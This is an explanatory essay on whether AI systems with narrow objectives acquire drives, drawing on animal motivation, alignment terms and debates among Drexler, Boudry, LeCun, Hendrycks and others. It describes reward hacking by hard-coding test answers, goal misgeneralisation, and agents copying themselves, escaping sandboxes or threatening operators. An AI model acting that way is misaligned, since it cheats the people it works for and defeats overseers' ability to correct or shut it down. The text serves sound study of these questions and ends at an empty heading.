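# Whether AI systems can be given clean objectives for narrow tasks without acquiring drives of their own

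## What an objective, a drive and a narrow task are

In artificial intelligence (AI), "objective" can mean the result people want from a system, the score they use to train or select it, or the result the system actually steers towards. Confusing these meanings is usually harmless in everyday speech, but the differences matter in a long-running dispute about whether people can build a capable system that does one job and has no further aims, such as staying in operation or seeking company. Animals do have such aims, and much of the vocabulary used in the dispute comes from the study of animals.

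### Drives in animals

A drive is a standing tendency to pursue something across many situations and tasks. A hungry rat looks for food in a maze, a barn or a cage. Biologists explain such behaviour on two levels, a distinction that *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* traces to Ernst Mayr. The proximate cause is the mechanism that controls the behaviour at the time, and the ultimate cause is the advantage that led natural selection to favour it.

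Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but animals do not try to maximise their descendants. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, explain that fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, plays out over more than a lifetime, so no animal could learn from the results in time to use them. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* makes the same point about long-term survival, because an animal cannot sense how its present behaviour affects it. Animals rely instead on what Price and Jones call proximate currencies, such as hunger, satiety and feelings of security. Their opening example is of herders in northern Kenya, who trade fast-breeding goats for slow-breeding camels once they have enough goats. An all-goat herd grows three times as fast, but a household that keeps only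 goats has a 0.4% chance of lasting in the long run, against nearly 70% for one with a mixed herd. Although the herders' choice serves fitness very well, Price and Jones think it extremely unlikely that any conscious aim of maximising fitness plays much part in it.

Fear works in the same way. According to *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations*, the fear system switches on in danger, or at a sign of danger such as a large creature, and typically leads to fighting, fleeing or freezing. The animal doesn't need to know why fleeing is useful. The social motives listed in *Compassion*, such as forming alliances and caring for offspring, are also directed at particular companions and young, and an infant's attachment is directed at its parent. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* attempts a full inventory and identifies 15 kinds of end-state, from eating nutritious food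 to having others recognise one's status. Most of them serve survival and reproduction only indirectly, and they can fail to serve reproduction at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives people who decide not to have children as a possible example.

The best-formalised kind of drive is homeostasis, the regulation of inner states such as temperature and blood glucose. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the body's condition as a point $H$ with one coordinate $h_i$ for each regulated quantity, and the ideal condition, or set point, as another point $H^*$. The drive is the distance between them:

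$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are constants that shape how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's condition by $K$, its reward is the drop in drive, $D(H) - D(H+K)$. Take temperature alone, with both constants at 1 and a set point of 37°C. An animal at 35°C has a drive of 2, and a patch of sun that warms it by 1.5 degrees is worth 1.5. For an animal already at 37°C the same patch of sun is worth −1.5, so what counts as a reward depends on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set point over time.

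The drive can also act before the need arises. In one experiment, animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the temperature drop faded. When the cue then came without the ethanol, body temperature rose above normal because the animals had learned to warm themselves in advance.

The cells involved in hunger include AgRP neurons, which are in the hypothalamus and become active when the body is short of energy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) found in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* that briefly stimulating these neurons before food arrived was enough to cause intense food-seeking and eating. But the distance formula is a simplification. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* assigns the need for food and the motivation to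 get it to separate populations of cells. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that the idea of reward as relief from a drive dominated psychology only until the 1970s.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* uses the word "goal" only for cases where an animal will perform an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, to get something. Moving up a chemical gradient towards food does not qualify, and neither does freezing by reflex. Regulation alone does not meet that standard either, so a thermostat, which holds a room at a set temperature by one fixed response, has no goal.

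### Where an AI system's objective comes from

The oldest method is to write the objective by hand. A classical chess engine contains an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up values for the pieces, the safety of the king and other features. The engine looks several moves ahead and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Anyone can open the code and read the objective.

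Most current systems learn instead. Their builders choose a loss, a number that measures how far the system's output is from the desired one, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to reduce it. For a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, the loss compares predicted positions of atoms with positions measured in laboratories. For a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, it measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of text. Unlike the chess engine, which uses its formula at every move, a trained network does not use its loss once training ends. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, what the system does then depends only on its own internal workings.

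In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Developers must decide what earns reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula for good work, so they use human ratings. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model on the comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. That model's predictions serve as the reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, this way to be helpful, truthful and harmless. But the raters were instructed to put helpfulness first, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization*, so the ratings reflected a slightly different objective from the stated one.

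Language models can also take an objective from their prompt, the text they receive at the start of a job, without any change to their parameters. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt for a programming agent, a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands. The agent must find or write a test that exposes the bug, confirm that the test fails, write the least code that makes it pass, and leave existing tests unchanged.

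### One job, four objectives

A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose an online shop miscalculates discounts, three tests fail, and the owner asks an agent to make them pass without changing any existing test.

The **intended objective** is what the people who build or use a system want it to do. Here, they want it to make the shop compute the right discount for every order without breaking anything else.

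The **specified objective** is what somebody writes down for the system, such as a reward function, a loss, a test or an instruction. Here it consists of three tests to pass and one prohibition. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, say that tests match an instruction exactly when every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They reviewed 731 widely used programming tasks and repaired or retired 480. About half of those had faults in the grading machinery. In 141 tasks the tests required something that the instruction never stated, and in 34 they were too weak. One set of tests would have accepted a storage feature in which the function for saving data did nothing and the function for fetching it always reported failure. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates the mismatch on purpose by changing an expected value, so that a test requires 5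 where the written description requires 4, and an agent can pass the test only by departing from the description. **Reward hacking** is scoring well on the specified objective in a way that defeats the intended one, as an agent would by hard-coding the answers for the shop's three test orders.

The **learned objective** is what a trained system actually steers towards. If the agent's developers trained it on thousands of such repairs and rewarded it when the tests passed, it might have learned to steer towards working code, or towards passing the tests by any means. Shah and colleagues imagine a third possibility, an agent that tries to get people to click "merge", the button programmers use to accept a change. As long as useful work is the surest way to achieve all three goals, nobody can tell these agents apart by their behaviour in training.

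Researchers disagree about what "steers towards" implies. For Shah and colleagues, a system has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a task well, and they require no inner representation or desire. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system pursues an objective only if it searches internally among options and ranks them by a criterion it contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no objective in this sense, because its designer did the searching. Observers can apply the looser definition using behaviour alone, but the stricter one, where it applies, gives more information about what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

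**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in a maze where it earns reward for reaching doors, all of which are red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects, it may go skilfully to the red objects. Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task, which rules out plain incompetence.

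An **in-context goal**, such as "Fix the shop's discounts", is one that a language model gets from its prompt and keeps only until the session ends. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied how a model maintains such a goal as it writes. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four programming sub-tasks and found a set of attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text, that carry the next sub-task to the output. When they made those heads read the task description from a different prompt, the model went on to write that prompt's next sub-task in about 94% of cases, even in another programming language. This suggests that the model repeatedly retrieves its goal from the prompt as it writes. The researchers call this a partial account, and their tasks were short and fully spelled out.

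Models can also pursue the wrong goal when the goal is given in context. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns each, in which it had to ask for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was. *Technical Report* (2025), which studied drift in agents' goals, found that the longer an agent had first worked towards a different goal, the more its stated goal differed from the one in its instructions.

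None of these lapses has to involve a drive, which would have to show up across many unrelated prompts. It is at least possible for training to produce a tendency that broad. **Emergent misalignment** is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. Sen Sharma and colleagues examined a model that had received further training on risky financial advice, and its answers to unrelated questions had also changed.

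### Goals that serve other goals

A **final goal** is one that a system seeks for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is one it seeks as a means to another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a small example, a grid world where an agent must fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach the target. The agent reached the target in 99.2% of trials. When the experimenters removed the door, the key still influenced the agent, though an ideal agent would have ignored it. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned in training to associate keys with progress, perhaps from games, and that the prompt did not fully override this association.

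**Instrumental convergence** is the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, serve almost any final goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro and, for acquiring resources, to Nick Bostrom. An agent halfway through the shop's repairs would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not finish them otherwise. **Corrigibility** is a system's readiness to let its operators correct it or switch it off despite such reasons.

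### What makes a task narrow

A narrow task is limited in subject, duration, resources and means, and has a stated test of success. The discount repair is narrow if the agent may work only on the shop's code, has an hour and a fixed amount of computing, must not change the existing tests, and finishes when they pass.

A task can be narrow in this sense whether or not the system doing it is. A chess engine takes in a position and puts out a legal move. A protein-structure predictor takes in a sequence of amino acids and puts out coordinates. Neither can do anything else. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) meant systems like these when they described narrow AI, in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, as skill at one specific, well-structured task, though they also noted that the language model GPT-3 could pick up various language tasks from a handful of examples. When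 a general language model is given one job, the job is narrow only because someone has set limits on it. The model still brings whatever it absorbed from its training text, and with tools it can issue any command that its environment will carry out.

People can state those limits in the instructions or enforce them through the system's environment. An earlier version of the tasks that Dan and colleagues reviewed told agents in writing not to edit the tests. The revised version drops that line. Instead, the grading program restores the test files before running them, and the agent's machine can reach only the model over the network. A written limit is part of the specified objective and works only as far as the system follows it, while an enforced limit, if it holds, works whatever the system is steering towards.

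### Three claims in one

To say that an AI system can have a clean objective for a narrow task, and no drives of its own, is to make three claims:

1. The written objective can match the intended one.
2. Training can instil that objective and nothing else.
3. Pursuing it need not produce unwanted instrumental goals.

Hubinger and colleagues call the problem behind the first claim outer alignment and the problem behind the second inner alignment. For a general language model, both problems come up twice, once when developers train it and again when a user writes a prompt and the model interprets it.

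Each claim can fail while the others hold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a case where only the second fails. A game-playing agent earned reward if and only if it collected a coin, as intended, but it learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. Only the first fails if the shop's agent learns exactly what its developers rewarded, passing the tests, but the tests are poor. It hard-codes three answers and stops, which cheats its owner but involves no drive to stay switched on. Only the third would fail if the tests were perfect and the agent aimed only to produce correct discounts, but it copied itself to another machine to make sure it finished them.

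## The case that AI systems have only the goals people give them

Researchers who think that an AI system can do one job and want nothing else usually begin by arguing that natural selection gave animals an urge to survive, and that AI systems never went through natural selection. Zador and LeCun (2019) made this case to a general audience in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Anthony Zador is a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

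In "Don't Fear the Terminator", Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In organisms it comes from instincts that natural selection built into even the simplest nervous systems. In AI, they write, intelligence and survival are "decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They think people overlook this because intelligence and dominance went together in our evolutionary history as primates. The two are less closely linked in some other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, though males of both species fight over mates.

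The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point in a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress. No law of complex systems, Pinker writes, turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and he offers women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without that defect. But these examples separate intelligence only from the wish to dominate. Elephants and women still protect their own lives, as Boudry concedes about women in a footnote. The case for AI systems without a survival drive therefore has to rest on how people make them. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told LeCun in 2019 that a machine needs only a goal, and no instinct, to have a reason to stay switched on.)

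### What selection acts on

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, makes this part of the case in most detail in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", an intelligent system is a single agent that, like an animal, pursues its own goals, preserves itself and resists limits. In the "resource frame", AI is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. Drexler thinks the creature frame comes naturally because every intelligence people knew before AI was a product of biological evolution.

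Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing passes on none of its DNA, so every ancestor of every living animal, going back billions of years, survived at least until it had reproduced. Traits such as sharp eyes or a good memory were useful only insofar as they helped with survival and reproduction.

Machine learning selects among settings of a network's parameters. Take a language model that is learning to predict text. If $\theta$ stands for all its parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next, the loss and the training step are:

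$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, so training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability. The formula has no term for how long the model will run, how many copies of it exist or whether someone will delete it. This is what Drexler means when he writes that the system's own persistence isn't in the training objective.

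He adds that the errors of a bad intermediate version of a network determine the next adjustment, while a failed organism is a dead end. Developers also select architectures, training procedures and data by how well the results perform. They copy good ideas from unrelated systems, whereas bats can never acquire bird wings.

Ordinary training therefore puts no direct pressure on a system to persist, but it might still produce a tendency to persist. Natural selection produced hunger and fear because they helped animals leave descendants. Training could likewise favour staying in operation if that helped a system score better. It is hard to see how it would help in plain text prediction, since the model's output has no effect on whether training continues. It is easier to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent that earns points only while its character is alive will learn to keep the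 character alive.

Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning can lead to self-preserving behaviour, but he argues that people still choose the reward, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. He calls the drives of organisms "foundational", because everything else in the organism developed around them, and calls goal-seeking that comes from particular training or design choices "contingent". The distinction is useful because developers can hope to remove a contingent tendency by changing the choice that led to it, although the tendency could do as much damage as a foundational one while it lasted.

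Drexler also lists five features that organisms can't do without and that are optional in an AI system:

| Feature | Why organisms need it | Why AI systems can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Species persist through it | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Organisms grow, heal and learn | Developers can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Users can start the system when they need it |
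| Action in the world | Organisms must act to survive | The system can persist without acting, and respond without initiating anything |
| Goal-directedness | All of an organism's capacities serve its fitness | It is one range of learned patterns, and capability doesn't depend on autonomous goals |

Continuity is an optional feature, but long jobs give developers a reason to build it in. Drexler agrees that systems will need lasting memory and skills, but he argues that these don't require a lasting self. He gives the example of a fleet of copies that pool what they learn through shared updates. Each copy benefits from the others' experience, and none has to outlast its job.

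### One workable design

According to Drexler, current systems show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. He thinks this can remain true at any level of capability. For large projects, he proposes dividing the work as human organisations do. Some models would draft alternative plans, others would assess them, and people would choose a plan or ask for a revision. Other systems would then carry out the plan within limits on their authority and resources, while others monitored the results.

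For the online shop with the faulty discounts, one model might draft three repairs and another might list the orders each would affect. The owner would choose a repair, and an agent would make only that change. Drexler says corrigibility isn't a problem when the plans themselves include continual revision. If the owner calls for a new plan, this doesn't set back an agent that has already finished its part.

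He also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. In his account, they must show that every sufficiently capable AI system becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he has to show only that at least one way of building capable systems keeps them bounded and steerable.

Drexler's claim that capable, bounded systems can exist is a fair answer to anyone who says they are impossible. It doesn't answer critics who say that companies will mostly prefer autonomous agents, or that a single dangerous system could do enormous harm, because both could be true even if some capable systems are bounded. Drexler himself says that capable systems are not automatically safe. His claim also still needs an example at the level of capability in dispute. Human organisations show that dividing up the work can succeed when the people in charge understand the plans they are choosing between.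 They are weaker evidence for cases where machines write the plans and the people choosing can't properly check them.

### The chess engine and the limited goal

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". He describes the goals of evolved creatures as bundles of non-negotiable drives that hold across contexts and belong to a coherent self, and those of digital systems as narrow targets that depend on context and involve no notion of a self.

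Boudry's main example is a chess engine. Saying that it wants to win helps people predict its moves, but its goal covers only one game, or even one move. No engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate, although, as he puts it, "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". He adds that decades of work have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

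*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project in Utrecht, explains more exactly why the engine doesn't protect itself. A chess program searches a space of legal moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. It can't choose to protect its power supply because no move does that. The post grants that this changes when a system has a wider range of possible actions. It says that if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

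The chess engine is therefore good evidence only that a system with a narrow set of possible actions can be extremely capable and have no drive to survive. An agent that can run any command on a computer has a much wider set, and some of those commands would affect whether it keeps running. Its goal may still be as limited as the engine's, but that would have to result from how its developers trained it, and the engine is not evidence of how that training turns out.

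Boudry advises making goals conditional and limited in time. He would tell a system to do X only while it is running and always subject to further instructions, and perhaps add that any resistance to shutdown sets its reward to zero. He also rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. These proposals concern the objective people specify. They leave open whether a system would learn that objective, and whether the conditions would have the intended effect if it did.

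### Drives that designers choose

LeCun's more recent proposals would deliberately give AI systems something like drives. In August 2025 remarks reported by Crest Africa, he suggested hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He compared these built-in objectives to the instincts or drives of animals and humans. The objectives would include "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simpler rules such as not running people over.

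LeCun calls the design objective-driven AI, and presented it in a 2024 lecture of that name as a route to systems that are "steerable and safe". It relies on a world model, a learned component that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. As LeCun explains in a conversation with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a person can specify a target state and let the system search for a sequence of actions that leads there. With guardrails added, a simple version of the search is:

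$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} C(s_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } j, t$$

where $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the actions, $s_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ of them, $C$ measures how far the final state is from the target, and $g_j$ is above zero whenever a state violates guardrail $j$. A delivery robot would compare routes by how close they bring the parcel to the door, and would discard any route on which it predicts a collision.

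In a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun contrasted this with language models, which he said rely on fine-tuning (further training) for their safety. He asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records his comparison with aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. The guardrails constrain every plan the search can return, but each covers only what its formula measures and what the world model predicts correctly. Submission to humans is harder to put into a formula than a collision.

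The full design also contains more familiar drives. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his description of an "intrinsic cost" that the system tries to keep low over the long run. Designers could build in a preference for a full energy supply, for interacting with people or for influencing the state of the world. A robot that preferred a full energy supply would have something close to an animal's homeostatic drive. LeCun's position therefore requires only that designers choose the drives well, not that AI systems have none.

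Yann LeCun's confidence hasn't changed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an October 2026 interview in which he also discussed recent incidents with rogue AI agents. He attributed these to leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run agents, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). A leak explains how an agent could get out. It doesn't explain why the agent used the leak, which is the question that bears on what the agent was steering towards.

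### Instrumental goals and imitated ones

People who hold this view disagree about instrumental convergence. Drexler accepts that systems that act on final goals, and don't merely reason about them, will tend to have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. He objects only when people apply the claim to anything sufficiently intelligent. Boudry calls the argument "too clever by half". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he says that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

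Drexler's version is easier to defend because Boudry's two causes leave out ordinary training. The game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, a goal that came from neither direct programming nor blind selection. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation and designs that keep a goal active over time can also produce goal-seeking. His condition is also awkward for LeCun, because a planner that searches for actions to reach a target and keeps an intrinsic cost low over the long run is acting on final goals. By Drexler's standard, the argument for instrumental convergence applies to it.

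Drexler and Boudry both acknowledge a further difficulty with language models. These models learn from text by people who value their lives and pursue power, so some products of natural selection reach them through their data, even though they never competed to survive. Drexler says that models can learn these patterns and use them when the context calls for it. Boudry regards the results as role-play. In his view, a model that threatens its operators in a staged scenario is continuing the story, just as it would write declarations of love in a romance. He still thinks present agents should not have unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, and that role-play which works like deception is reason enough to withhold it.

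### Whether competition brings natural selection back

The argument from evolution assumes that AI systems are not already subject to natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that they are. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, that the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well.

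Selective copying can spread a trait quickly. Suppose 1% of the copies of an assistant have a new trait, and in every round people copy those 10% more often than the rest. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of copies with the trait to copies without it is $(0.01/0.99)\times 1.1^n$, so those with the trait are in the majority after 49 rounds.

Hendrycks expects the winning traits to be selfish, because natural selection so often produces selfish animals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines a trait as selfish if it expands AI's influence at human expense. By that definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors behaves selfishly, even if it has no motive.

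Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill an aggressive dog or stop it from breeding. A population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if the animals escape and choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this test because people decide which ones to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

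Boudry and Friederich also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They consider AI development a marginal case because designers foresee some effects of their changes, make large leaps and take ideas from rival systems. They argue that Hendrycks proves only that selection occurs in Lewontin's minimal sense, and then draws a conclusion that requires blind selection.

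They are right on that point. The arithmetic above gives the same result whether the new trait is helpfulness or cunning, so what spreads depends on what the people copying the assistant prefer. But the comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring, because dogs still eat, flee and fight for their lives. Breeding shows that people can weaken aggression, but not that they can produce an animal with no survival drive. Drexler's argument that training puts no direct pressure on an AI system to survive is still the better reason to expect it to have no such drive. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality. Drexler worries about selection for pleasing people, which has already made social media products addictive and divisive.

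Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfish traits. They reply that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove. This reply works against Hendrycks, but not if the selfishness came from another source, such as imitation or a badly chosen reward. They say they leave such scenarios aside.

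Boudry's later writing has a related problem. In *What Does AI Want?* he says that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it, which he takes as a sign that domestication is working. But if companies select against deception, a model's propagation does depend on whether it deceives, at least when people notice. Retraining removes only the deception that developers catch, so it could favour either honesty or deception that is harder to detect.

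### Evolvable AI and systems that copy themselves

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Their example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

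They think that some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests it. Agents that do well can become parents of further versions, and the process also improves the system's ability to rewrite itself. Boudry answers that people set the programming tests, so they still decide which agents reproduce. He is correct about the current system, but the tests reward programming skill and don't check whether an agent remains easy to control.

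Müller and colleagues press this point in passages that Boudry quotes. They argue that farmers bred animals for milk or fur, which did not affect whether the farmers could control them. Developers, however, breed AI systems for cognitive capacity, and people control other species largely because they have more of it than those species do. Boudry replies with his example of chess engines, but this has the same problem as before, because a chess engine cannot act outside the game, however skilled it is.

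Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and that some users will select for virality or for evading filters. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, some of them malicious, and notes that breeders' varied preferences produced many different kinds of dogs. Boudry thus answers the claim that selection has become blind, but concedes that some breeders may want the traits that everyone else fears.

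In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare failures. The arithmetic supports them. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 independent tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing. Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected by outward traits for millennia without understanding the underlying biology. But a dog's rare failure usually harms only those near it, while millions of copies of one AI system would share the same flaw.

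In their reply, Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, or broke into other machines and put copies there. They say this ability makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible, but don't claim that evolution produced it. Copying alone isn't enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so they don't adapt. A self-copying AI system would begin to evolve only if its copies differed in ways that further copies inherited, and if those differences affected which copies survived. Identical copies of a model's parameters wouldn't qualify, but an agent that rewrote its own instructions or code each time it copied itself might.

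If that happened outside human control, Boudry agrees that the survivors would resist attempts to switch them off. He thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose. Attempts to remove them would favour the copies that were hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders, and doubts that it would end in catastrophe. Müller and colleagues fear that it could. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Both sides support restrictions on self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) observe in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first need a reproducible way to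 tell when a system is evolvable enough to call for such controls.

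## The case that only living things can want to survive

A self-copying AI system that had evolved to resist deletion would be hard to remove, but it might still not want to survive. Researchers in the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that starts from how organisms keep themselves alive, think that only a system that must maintain its own existence can want anything. Current AI systems, unlike living things, don't have to do this, so in the enactive view they have no wants of their own, whatever process produced them.

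### How a cell keeps itself going

The approach grew out of work by the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana and the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela. They coined the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, for a network of processes that makes its own components and boundary. A cell is the simplest example. Its membrane keeps the chemicals that its metabolism needs from drifting apart, and its metabolism makes the materials that repair the membrane.

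Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, turn this loop into a general test. An investigator interferes with one process at a time and notes which others stop. Changing the setting on a thermostat only alters the temperature of the room, but unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation altogether. The power supply is therefore an enabling condition of the regulation, and the setting isn't. If $a \to b$ means that $b$ stops when $a$ does, a set of processes $N$ is "operationally closed" when

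$$\text{for every } p \in N \text{ there are other processes } q, r \in N \text{ with } q \to p \text{ and } p \to r.$$

In a cell, the membrane and the metabolism depend on each other, forming a closed network. Such a network can still depend on outside things that don't depend on it, as plants depend on the sun.

Closure is easy to achieve, even in a simple grid of numbers on a computer where each square's stable state depends on its neighbours'. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add a second condition, precariousness, meaning that each process in the network would stop without the rest of the network, even with outside support. They call a system autonomous if it meets both conditions. Such a system lasts only because its parts, which are always decaying, keep making up for one another's decay.

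A candle flame arguably gets this far, since its heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. But a flame can't change what it does when the wax runs low. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added the ability to make such changes as a requirement. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* explains that he had noticed a tension in autopoiesis. A cell must be open to matter and energy from outside to produce itself, but it must be closed to remain distinct from its surroundings. It copes by regulating what passes through its membrane according to its own state and the conditions around it.

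Di Paolo calls this ability adaptivity, and it is what makes things good or bad for the cell. Sugar is good for the cell and a torn membrane is bad because of how each affects its chances of survival. Nobody outside the cell has to set that standard. Bacteria provide some evidence that even very simple behaviour can depend on such needs. Di Paolo and Thompson point out that some species aren't attracted to chemicals that closely resemble their food and trigger their sensors, but that they can't metabolise. This counts against the assumption, which researchers held for decades, that bacteria swim towards food in the same way whether or not they are short of energy.

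The step from "the cell will stop without sugar" to "sugar is good for the cell" is open to dispute. *Living systems*, a critique of this branch of enactivism, asks whether talk of purpose fits living things at all, and contrasts Maturana's answer with the enactive one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is more sympathetic, crediting enactivism with recognising that meaning comes from within a self-producing system. But it warns against leaving agency "at the level of suggestive metaphors", and says the idea becomes empty if it applies to any system for which an observer can identify a preferred state. The enactive test at least avoids the second problem, because it requires a system to maintain itself, and a thermostat that keeps a room near a preferred temperature doesn't do that.

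The enactivist test also classifies systems very differently from the definition on which a system has a goal only if it would perform an arbitrary action to get something. A bacterium swimming towards food doesn't meet that definition, but a programming agent that will try any available command to make its code pass a test may well meet it. Enactivists say that the bacterium has goals and the agent doesn't. Some of the disagreement about whether AI systems want things is therefore about which of these abilities the word "want" should refer to.

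### Why a language model fails the test

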